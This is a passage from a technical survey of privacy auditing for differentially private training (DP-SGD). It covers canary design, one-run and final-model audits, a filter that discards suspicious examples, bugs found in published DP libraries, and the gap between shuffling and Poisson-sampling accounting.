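The MNIST result suggests that hiding the intermediate models gives little protection in full-batch training. To see why, suppose the canary adds C to one coordinate at every step, where the noise has standard deviation σC. An auditor who sees all T steps has T independent measurements with μ = 1/σ each, which compose to √T/σ. The final model contains only their total, in which the canary contributes TC and the noise has standard deviation √T · σC, so the ratio is again √T/σ. Because the signal and the amount of noise are the same at every step, the auditor loses no evidence by seeing only the total.

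Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, tested this on real networks, training 5,000 models per audit. Before training, their auditor fixed a sequence of canary gradients, one for each of the 250 steps, all of length C and in the same single coordinate. After training, the auditor measured how far that coordinate had moved from its starting value. The proven ε is about 24 with their noise multiplier of 4, and the audit was tight on two CIFAR-10 networks.

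Ordinary examples barely disturbed the measurement, because their gradients were spread over 62,000 parameters in one network and 11 million in the other. In a network with only 68 parameters, a randomly chosen coordinate no longer gave a tight audit, so the auditor had to simulate the training and pick the coordinate that moved least.

Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy to a record used in every step. This conclusion is about the worst case. An ordinary photograph does not produce the same gradient 250 times in a row, but they cite work on manipulated networks in which a chosen input nearly does.

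### When the canary skips steps

The calculation changes if the canary enters only some steps. Cebere and colleagues kept 250 insertions but spread them over 1,250 or 6,250 steps. Their auditor knew which steps contained the canary, so the standard bound stayed the same. The final model, however, also collects noise from the steps without the canary. If the canary did not affect the other gradients, μ would fall by a factor of √5 in the first case and 5 in the second. The final model's ε would then be about 8.6 or 3.3, compared with the proven bound of 24. In the experiments, the audits' estimates did fall further below the proven bound as the insertions became rarer, but they still clearly beat those from an audit that used a mislabelled image.

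The proof cannot use the extra noise because a canary's early push could move the model to a region where every later batch pushes it in a direction that reveals the canary. To see how much this could matter, Cebere and colleagues simulated a single parameter with a loss they designed. The canary enters only the first step. Every later batch produces a gradient of the maximum size, whose sign depends on which side of C/2 the parameter is on. C/2 best separates a first step with the canary from one without it.

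When batches were large relative to the noise, the canary was as easy to detect 25 steps later as it was after the first step. With small batches, the audit's bound fell but settled at a constant above zero, whereas in the convex case it would have kept falling towards zero. The fall suggests that hiding the intermediate models can help in non-convex training with small batches, but doesn't prove it, since another loss function might leak more. The experiment also shows that no theorem covering non-convex losses in general can guarantee that an early record's privacy loss fades away completely.

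The audits in both papers convert error rates with the Gaussian formula, which is not always exact when steps are hidden. In a two-stage example from Modi and colleagues, the first stage draws Gaussian noise and keeps it secret, and the second adds the record to a new noisy output only if the secret draw was positive. The output is an even mixture of two Gaussians, and no μ-GDP curve describes it. Cebere and colleagues compared the observed curves with Gaussian ones in two of their settings and found a negligible difference.

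### A forecast from linear losses

*The Last Iterate Advantage* proposes an estimate for the final model that anyone can compute before training. It assumes that the loss is linear, so that every example's gradient stays the same throughout. With Poisson sampling, and in units of the clipping norm, the auditor must then tell apart

canary present: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

canary absent: N(0, σ²T).

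The summed scores of Agrawal and colleagues follow the same distributions. With small batches, an auditor who sees every step can do better than a plain sum, but one who sees only the final model may have only that sum.

The paper compares the estimate with audits of an image classifier and of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. For the image classifier, the auditors trained 512 models with a canary and 512 without. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 on a collection of conversations.

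| Model | Batch size | Proven ε | Linear-loss estimate | Audit's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

As batch size decreases, the proven ε rises steeply while the estimate and the audit result barely change. The paper takes this as a sign that large batches, the current best practice, may be unnecessary for privacy when only the final model is public. Avoiding them would be useful because they require a lot of compute. But the audits found so little leakage at every batch size that they could easily have missed a difference, so the argument depends mainly on the linear estimate.

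The paper constructs cases where the true ε exceeds the estimate, so the estimate is not a guarantee. In a mild case, a quadratic penalty on the parameters partly erases the earlier steps. With three steps, the true ε is 2.274, while the linear calculation gives 2.222. Across a range of settings, the excess from such penalties was at most 3%. In two far worse cases, an attacker with the final model learns as much as one who saw every step. One uses an artificial penalty that moves each parameter's value into the next coordinate at every step and multiplies it by a large constant. The later noise is then too small to matter, and the final model contains a separate noisy record of every step. The other has a similar effect without a penalty, using training examples designed to preserve the record.

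So any proof of a smaller ε for the final model needs an assumption that excludes such constructions. No one expects them in normal training, and all the paper's audits of real models stayed below the linear estimate.

With gradient canaries, artificial data whose other gradients were zero, and 100,000 runs on each side, the bound came close to the linear estimate except when training had very few steps. With ordinary images the bound was much lower, and canary images did better than canary gradients. This is hard to reconcile with the tight audits by Cebere and colleagues, or with the one-run audit by Agrawal and colleagues. If the learning rate is constant and the trainer takes plain gradient steps, a score that sums a coordinate's readings is proportional to the coordinate's total movement, so an auditor could compute it from the first and last models alone. Training methods that break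 this relation, such as averaging the parameters over time, might explain the discrepancy.

### The search for a stronger canary

If the linear estimate is roughly right, the CIFAR-10 audit at a proven ε of 8 detected about a quarter of the leakage. Sampling error explains only a small part of the shortfall, because with 1,024 models, an ideal attack on a true ε of 6.34 would typically certify about 5. A weak canary is the more likely cause.

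Modi and colleagues found that, with the same training algorithm, the choice of canary changed the measured leakage by a factor of six. They audited a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 10, training 400 models for each canary. A mislabelled photograph gave a lower bound of 0.47, an image altered to mislead the classifier gave 1.14, and a ClipBKD canary gave 2.93. ClipBKD places the canary along the direction in which the training images vary least, where few other examples influence the model.

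The search for better canaries has barely begun for language models. The Gemma 2 audit built its canaries from tokens in the model's vocabulary that never appear in the conversations. *The Last Iterate Advantage* leaves the design of better canaries to future work. Until someone tests them, we can't tell whether the audit's lower bound of 2.1 is below the proven 8 because the model leaks less than the proof allows or because the canaries are too weak to detect the leakage.

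### One run and one model

A one-run audit of the final model has the same difficulty with canaries, and it also has to insert hundreds or thousands of them at once. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports that earlier audits with 1,000 canaries gave a lower bound of about 1.3 for a proven ε of 4. Modi and colleagues got a lower bound of only 0.20 for a proven ε of 10 when they applied the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues to a CIFAR-10 network with 500 mislabelled canaries, even though they tried many combinations of guesses and kept the best.

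Adding more canaries does not reliably raise the bound. In preliminary tests with a proven ε of 8, Liu and Xiong found that the bound fell as they added canaries taken from the ordinary photographs. The network learns the same features from similar images with the same label, so it relies less on memorising any one of them. The bound tended to rise, though unevenly, when they added mislabelled images, which have less in common.

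The training settings that gave high bounds tended to give poor accuracy, and in the tests with mislabelled canaries the model was no longer useful. Starting from a model pre-trained on 5,000 extra examples improved both the bound and the accuracy. Annamalai and De Cristofaro had doubted that their idea would transfer easily to one-run audits. The idea depends on keeping the other gradients small, but a one-run audit adds many canaries with large gradients.

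The share of ordinary examples seems to matter less. Steinke and colleagues recommended randomising every training example where possible. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) compared this with randomising only half and found no clear benefit from randomising them all. If anything, the bounds were slightly higher with half.

The same paper also improves the attack. A canary's raw error score can be low because the model has memorised it or because the image is easy to classify. The quantile-regression attack uses held-out examples to learn what range of scores to expect for an image that was not in the training data, then compares each canary's score with its own expected range. This raised the lower bounds. In these tests, neither the original conversion from guesses to ε nor the later one based on trade-off curves was always better.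 An auditor who computes both bounds and reports the larger must correct for that selection.

In UniAud, the method that Liu and Xiong propose, the auditor supplies the entire training dataset and specifies the network architecture. The trainer runs the normal code once, with a normal starting point, learning rate and batch size. The auditor may then query the final model but cannot see its parameters. In the terminology of Annamalai and colleagues' survey, this is an efficient, end-to-end audit.

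The dataset consists of random inputs with random labels. It contains no general pattern, so the network can reduce its error only by memorising individual examples, whose inputs have little in common because they are random and high-dimensional. After training, the auditor draws a second random label for each input and compares the model's error on the two labels. A lower error on one suggests that it was the label used in training. Each canary has its own baseline, so the auditor doesn't need to rank canaries by raw error.

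Liu and Xiong report that UniAud matches audits that use thousands of runs. However, the auditor guesses which of two labels the trainer used, so the neighbouring datasets differ in one replaced record, and replacing a record can have up to twice the effect of adding or removing one. If the proven ε comes from the standard add-or-remove accounting, comparing the audit's estimate with it makes the audit look tighter than it is.

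UniAud also measures only what the code does with random data, which is enough to test the code but not to measure how much a useful model leaks. An extended version therefore trains the network on its real task and, through a second output layer, on a separate task of memorising random tags. The auditor can then examine a model that the trainer intends to use, but the trainer has to change how the model is built.

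### Filtering out suspicious examples

Modi and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers try to reduce the audited lower bound as well as the proven upper bound, and they offer a filter that reduces the audited bound. After each pass through the data, the filter scores every remaining example and discards those with the highest scores, usually five in each class. The default score is the largest coordinate of the example's clipped gradient. Over 100 passes, the filter removes 8% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

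Choosing which examples to remove based on the data could easily break the privacy proof, but this filter doesn't, because an example's score depends only on the example itself and on models that are already private. If two datasets differ in one record, the examples they share receive the same scores, so the datasets still differ in only one record after the filter removes the k highest-scoring examples from each. The composition proof allows each step to depend on earlier outputs, so it still applies with the same ε.

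The table gives the lower bounds for a proven ε of 10, from 400 models each.

| Dataset | Canary | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST | Misleading image | 3.03 | 0 |
| MNIST | ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 |
| MNIST | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Misleading image | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 |

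The filter reduced test accuracy by less than one percentage point in these experiments. It did less well on shopping records, where accuracy fell from 88% to 83% at the same proven ε. The bound there was still between 0.9 and 1.3 when the auditor chose the threshold on separate models. In the one-run audit with 500 mislabelled canaries, the bound fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

A filter for unusual examples disproportionately removes members of small groups. Modi and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that one colour was rare within each class. When the rare colour made up 0.5% of a class, the filter removed every digit of that colour. At 5%, it removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of them. These records also most need protection, because without the filter, a canary from a small group gave a bound of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for one from a large group.

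### Better privacy or a blind spot

Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be near zero either because the filtered algorithm leaks much less than the theory allows or because current audits miss some of the leakage.

For the canaries in the table, the first explanation is convincing. A model cannot memorise an example that the filter removes early, and in one experiment the filter removed the canary after about six of 100 passes. Modi and colleagues also tried to design a canary that the filter would not remove. Optimising it directly would have required differentiating through the whole training run, so they used the untrained model's error as a substitute and added a penalty for being caught by the filter. Their best canary was removed at the 17th pass on average. Without the filter, it gave a bound of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the image they had started from. With the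 filter, it gave a bound of zero.

However, a lower bound of zero is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because with 200 models on each side, even an ideal attack on an algorithm with a true ε of 1 would usually give a bound of zero. The audits also started training from random parameters, even though Annamalai and De Cristofaro had nearly doubled the bound on MNIST by starting from pre-trained ones.

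Success also depends on matching the canary to the score. On CIFAR-10, Modi and colleagues tried ten ways of scoring examples against a blank canary. Six left a bound between 1.1 and 1.4. The three that brought it to zero all test for gradients with a few unusually large coordinates. A blank image tends to produce such a gradient because an input of zeros contributes nothing to the weights of the first layer.

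A gradient can avoid that signature and keep its full length C if it is spread evenly over many coordinates. With a million coordinates, each is only C/1,000 in size, so the default filter would be unlikely to pick the gradient out. Nasr and colleagues found spread-out gradients almost as easy to detect as concentrated ones when every step is visible. The filter should therefore make little difference to the true ε against an adversary who can insert gradients and watch the training. Modi and colleagues' own tests with inserted gradients support this. When 500 canary gradients stayed just below the filter's cut-off, their combined leakage was the same with and without the filter. In another attack, two groups of canaries cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group, and the leakage rose from 4.4 to 27.3. (Both figures measure the effect of the whole group, so they do not contradict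 a proven ε of 10 for one record.) Attempts to reproduce the second attack with training examples failed because the auditor could not control the size of their gradients throughout training.

The privacy proof suggests that an auditor could also look for evidence of the canary in how well the final model fits other examples. The filter removes a fixed number of examples, so when it discards the canary, it keeps another example that it would otherwise have removed. The final model may fit that example better as a result, which an auditor who measures only the error on the canary would miss. Modi and colleagues checked for this on MNIST by using each of the other training examples, one at a time, to detect whether the canary was present. The best of them gave a much weaker bound than the canary had given without the filter, and that bound fell to zero when they chose the threshold on separate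 models. But the example kept in the canary's place probably differs from run to run, which would spread the evidence thinly over many examples, and testing one at a time could not combine it.

On this evidence, the filter protects the kinds of outliers that auditors usually insert, but it is unproven that the filter lowers the true ε for every possible training example. A stronger test would start from pre-trained parameters, use a canary image whose gradient is large but evenly spread, and combine the errors on all the examples near the filter's cut-off.

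## Finding faults in real and altered implementations

Audits are also used to find code that leaks more than its stated ε allows, but a loose audit misses smaller faults. If an audit recovers a share s of the true ε, it can detect a fault only if the fault raises ε by a factor of more than 1/s. An audit that recovers 40% misses a fault that doubles ε, because the factor must exceed 2.5. For an audit that recovers 84%, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

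This rule overrates the binomial method of Steinke and colleagues. With 5,000 canaries, the method can report an ε of at most about 7.4, so it would pass code that adds no noise if the claimed ε were 8.

### Three planted faults

Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in DP-SGD, one at a time, and audited each altered version with one training run on CIFAR-10. The auditor inserted gradient canaries and saw every step. The claimed ε was 8 throughout. The last three columns give the lower bounds.

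| Code | True ε | Binomial method | f-DP method | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for a clipping norm of C/2, gradients clipped to C | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The binomial method detected none of the faults. The f-DP method of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which allows for dependence between guesses, detected two. It missed the doubled training steps, which raised ε by a factor of only 1.5. The Gaussian-score method, which fits Gaussians to the canaries' scores, detected all three. Its smallest margin, 9.78 against 8, is still much larger than the normal variation between runs.

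In this set-up, the Gaussian method would typically detect a fault only if the noise were at least roughly 12% too small. The present and absent scores are normally 1.56 standard deviations apart, and the distance would have to grow to about 1.77 for the typical bound to pass 8.

Detecting a fault does not identify its cause, so the programmer would still have to search the code. Halving the noise and doubling the sampling rate both double the distance between the two groups of scores, so each of the three methods returned nearly the same bound for both faults.

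All three planted errors leave the scores close to Gaussian, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. Several plausible faults would not show up in these scores:

- If one step in 2,500 had no noise, that step would expose every canary in its batch, but the summed scores would hardly change.
- If two layers received identical noise, an attacker could subtract one from the other. Each coordinate's noise would still look normal on its own.
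- If the code failed to clip, a canary gradient inserted at length C would not reveal it, because it needs no clipping.

### Errors in published training code

In 2022, an open-source system called backpropagation clipping was reported to reach 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with an ε of 0.21, about 30 times lower than the state of the art. It clips the signals that pass through each layer of the network instead of each example's finished gradient. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited it using only the final models. The canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and the score was the model's error on that image.

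Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without. The attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second, which gives ε > 2.79 with near certainty. They say that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence. That count excludes the 28,000 models they used to choose the image and the threshold.

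The cause was dividing by the batch size twice. The training loss was averaged over the batch, so each example's signal was already divided by the batch size of 4,096 before clipping. The code then divided the assumed maximum influence of an example by 4,096 again, which made the noise too small by that factor. A rough calculation puts the worst-case ε in the thousands, so the audit measured only a tiny part of the possible leak. It succeeded because the claimed ε was so low, and it could not have contradicted a claim of 8.

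Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a check that requires no attack. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, the gradient's norm cannot exceed the batch size times s, but in the faulty code it did.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* tested an error of the same kind, in which the code divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping but adds noise as if it had divided afterwards. When the auditor could see every training step, one run was enough to detect the error at every privacy level tested. The binomial method detected it only when the claimed ε was small, as expected from its ceiling.

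Nasr and colleagues describe a fault in an official DP-SGD example for JAX, a Google programming library. The example used the same random seed to generate noise for different groups of parameters, until a contributor corrected it. The researchers did not audit that code but planted a related fault in which the seed could take only 100 values, so only 100 noise vectors were possible. An attacker who knows the seeds could try each one and subtract the noise exactly.

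They used their step-by-step audit with gradient canaries and two trained models, this time checking single steps, without random sampling, against a claimed ε of 1.27. The Gaussian DP method detected the limited seeds, but the direct (ε, δ) formula did not. Even the Gaussian DP method would probably have missed the original JAX fault, because reusing noise across layers does not change the noise in any one coordinate.

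Every method detected an altered implementation that clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, but the direct formula certified an ε below 10 while the Gaussian method certified more than 35. With the noise set slightly too low, the Gaussian method detected the fault at a true ε of 1.57, while the other methods missed it even at 2.17.

### Running the code twice

An auditor with the source code can look for many faults without estimating ε. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, call this grey-box auditing. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets:

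1. During the first run, the tool records every call to a noise-adding function, including its input, its settings, its output and the state of the random number generator.
2. During the second run, the tool returns the recorded outputs instead of generating new noise, and restores the random state after each call.
3. The tool compares the two runs. Any difference outside the inputs to the noise-adding functions means that private data has reached code that should not depend on it.
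4. The tool measures how far those inputs moved. If the distance exceeds the maximum influence that the program declared, the noise is too small.

Two executions are enough if the auditor trusts the noise-adding functions. If not, an extended version of the tool runs each function many times on its recorded inputs, which takes far less computation than retraining a model. The auditor must be able to mark these functions in the source code and control all the randomness.

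Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries and report 13 violations. Most were in tools for statistics or synthetic data. SmartNoise, for example, removed extreme values from a dataset and then computed a covariance from the original data. MOSTLY AI ran two private calculations but counted only one against the privacy budget. One of the faults they describe is a safe error, because it makes SmartNoise's accounting report more leakage than necessary.

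The auditors found one fault in Opacus, Meta's DP-SGD library, and none in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy. The clean results are weak evidence of correctness because the tests used small synthetic datasets, and a tool of this kind can miss any fault that depends on untested data or a rare random event. The count of 13 faults is also incomplete, since the auditors stopped at the first fault in each implementation.

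Grey-box tests and canary audits complement each other. A canary audit that inserts a gradient of length C would not reveal missing clipping, but a grey-box test does when its dataset contains an example with a large gradient.

### When the dataset's size sets the divisor

The fault in Opacus is that it divides the noisy sum of gradients by a number calculated from the size of the dataset. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added record, the size is private, and the divisor can reveal it. Cebere and colleagues consider this a violation mainly for small datasets.

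In a May 2026 paper presented as a corrected analysis of DP-SGD, Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is much wider, because the standard proof leaves out the division by batch size. They found that Opacus divided by the actual batch size in version 0.13.0 and by the expected size from 0.14.0 through the 1.4 releases. Since version 1.5, it has divided by the expected size rounded down to a whole number.

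A short calculation shows why the number of parameters matters. Suppose the divisor is proportional to the dataset size N. One extra record then changes the scale of the noise by a fraction of about 1/N. An attacker who combines n coordinates over T steps can detect this with

μ ≈ √(2nT) / N,

provided the other gradients are negligible, as the worst case allows. With a million parameters, 2,500 steps and 50,000 records, μ is about 1.4. That alone corresponds to an ε of about 6.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Random sampling does not reduce this leak, because the divisor changes at every step, including those the record does not join.

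With rounding, adding one record to a dataset of most sizes doesn't change the rounded number, so nothing leaks. But differential privacy must also hold for a dataset where the extra record raises the rounded number from 4,095 to 4,096. The noise then changes by one part in 4,096, about 12 times the change in the previous example.

Wang and colleagues audited single steps of four published training methods, three of which use Opacus. The measured leakage exceeded the standard guarantee in all four and grew with the number of output coordinates. The audits used small datasets because tight audits on large ones would have taken too much computation. They confirm that the effect exists but do not measure it over a full training run. The theoretical analysis is tight only when every step uses the whole dataset. With sampling, it gives an upper limit on leakage, which attackers might not be able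 to reach.

The paper's criticism is correct for code that computes the divisor from a private dataset size N. The problem disappears if the trainer fixes the divisor in advance, or if N is public and neighbouring datasets have the same size. Canary audits are poorly suited to finding this problem. In a one-run audit, the dataset's size is already random because thousands of coin flips decide which canaries are included, and the divisor reveals at most how many were.

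### Shuffled batches with Poisson accounting

A more common mismatch is that many trainers shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, but report the ε for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proved that shuffling can leak substantially more than Poisson sampling in a simplified model of DP-SGD. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result from one pass through the data to many.

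The leak comes from the fixed batch size. Suppose that, along one direction, the canary's gradient is +1 and every other gradient is −1. A batch of B ordinary examples sums to −B, and the canary's batch sums to −B + 2. If an empty record replaces the canary, its batch sums to −B + 1. One batch therefore differs from the rest whether or not the canary is present, and the attacker only has to judge by how much. In the worst case for Poisson sampling, the other gradients are zero and an absent canary adds nothing to any batch, so the attacker must look for a weak signal that could be in any of them.

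*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited this simplified mechanism with the settings from two published papers on private training. It found a substantial gap in about two-thirds of 101 settings. The table shows some of the largest gaps and a CIFAR-10 setting where the two values nearly agree.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Steps per pass | Reported ε | Audited lower bound |
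|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 11 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 254 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 781 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The auditors had no trade-off curve for shuffling and had to use the direct (ε, δ) formula, so each audit used ten million simulated runs. With that many runs, even a perfect attack could not certify an ε much above 14, so the true ε may be larger than the highest values found.

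These bounds assume an adversary who controls every gradient. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real networks with a weaker adversary, who inserts the canary's gradient and one opposing gradient in every other batch. On a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, the lower bound was 3.46 for batches of 100 examples and 0.96 for batches of 1,000. Each audit used a million observations, and one on this type of network took about 17 hours. When the adversary could insert only the canary's gradient, as in the standard gradient-canary audit, every bound was below the claimed ε, so that audit would have missed the mismatch.

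Showing that code isn't using Poisson sampling takes less evidence than showing that its claimed ε is wrong. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 1, 1,000 models were enough to contradict the exact trade-off curve for Poisson sampling, while contradicting the (ε, δ) claim took 10,000.

Careless shuffling leaks even more. With a reported ε of 0.1, the bound was 0.09 for correct shuffling, 0.29 when 10,000 examples were shuffled only within blocks of 1,000, and 1.00 when batches were formed first and then their order was shuffled. Annamalai and colleagues found this last pattern in 290 public code files, about 2.6% of those they searched, though in projects for ordinary rather than private training.

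### Which sampling schemes have tight bounds

An audit can refute a privacy claim without a tight upper bound on the privacy loss, but showing that the audit itself is tight requires one. Whether such a bound is available depends on how the trainer chooses batches.

| Sampling scheme | Upper bound | Is it tight? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset at every step | Gaussian formula | Yes |
| Poisson sampling | Numerical accounting | Yes, apart from small numerical error |
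| Random allocation, one step per pass | Numerical accounting | Yes, apart from small numerical error |
| Shuffling into equal batches | Treats the order as known to the attacker | Not in general |

In random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, each example goes into one randomly chosen step per pass, independently of the others. Batch sizes vary, so one example does not displace another as it does in shuffling. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) computes the privacy loss of random allocation to any chosen accuracy. It reports that, with the same noise and expected batch size, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings.

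Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, prove that some Poisson calculations carry over to random allocation, including certain moments of the privacy loss, but the full Poisson trade-off curve does not. Engineers who combine many steps with that curve could report too small an ε, and an auditor who tested against it could report a fault in correct code.

In September 2026, Che and Xu still describe tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) explains that Chua and colleagues' results give only a lower bound on the privacy loss. Assuming that the attacker knows which batch contains each example gives a valid upper bound, but it ignores any protection from the random order.

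The two bounds can meet when there is very little noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) reports that they agree to within 0.01 for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and σ of about 0.29. In that setting ε is already 19.5 after one pass over the data, so the bound is tight only when the guarantee provides almost no privacy.

At more useful noise levels, the audits by Annamalai and colleagues approached but never exceeded Chua and colleagues' lower bounds for the simplified mechanism. Those lower bounds may therefore be the true values, but no one has proved this. To compare an audit with a tight bound, a trainer can switch to random allocation or Poisson sampling. Chua and colleagues showed how to run Poisson sampling efficiently on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines.
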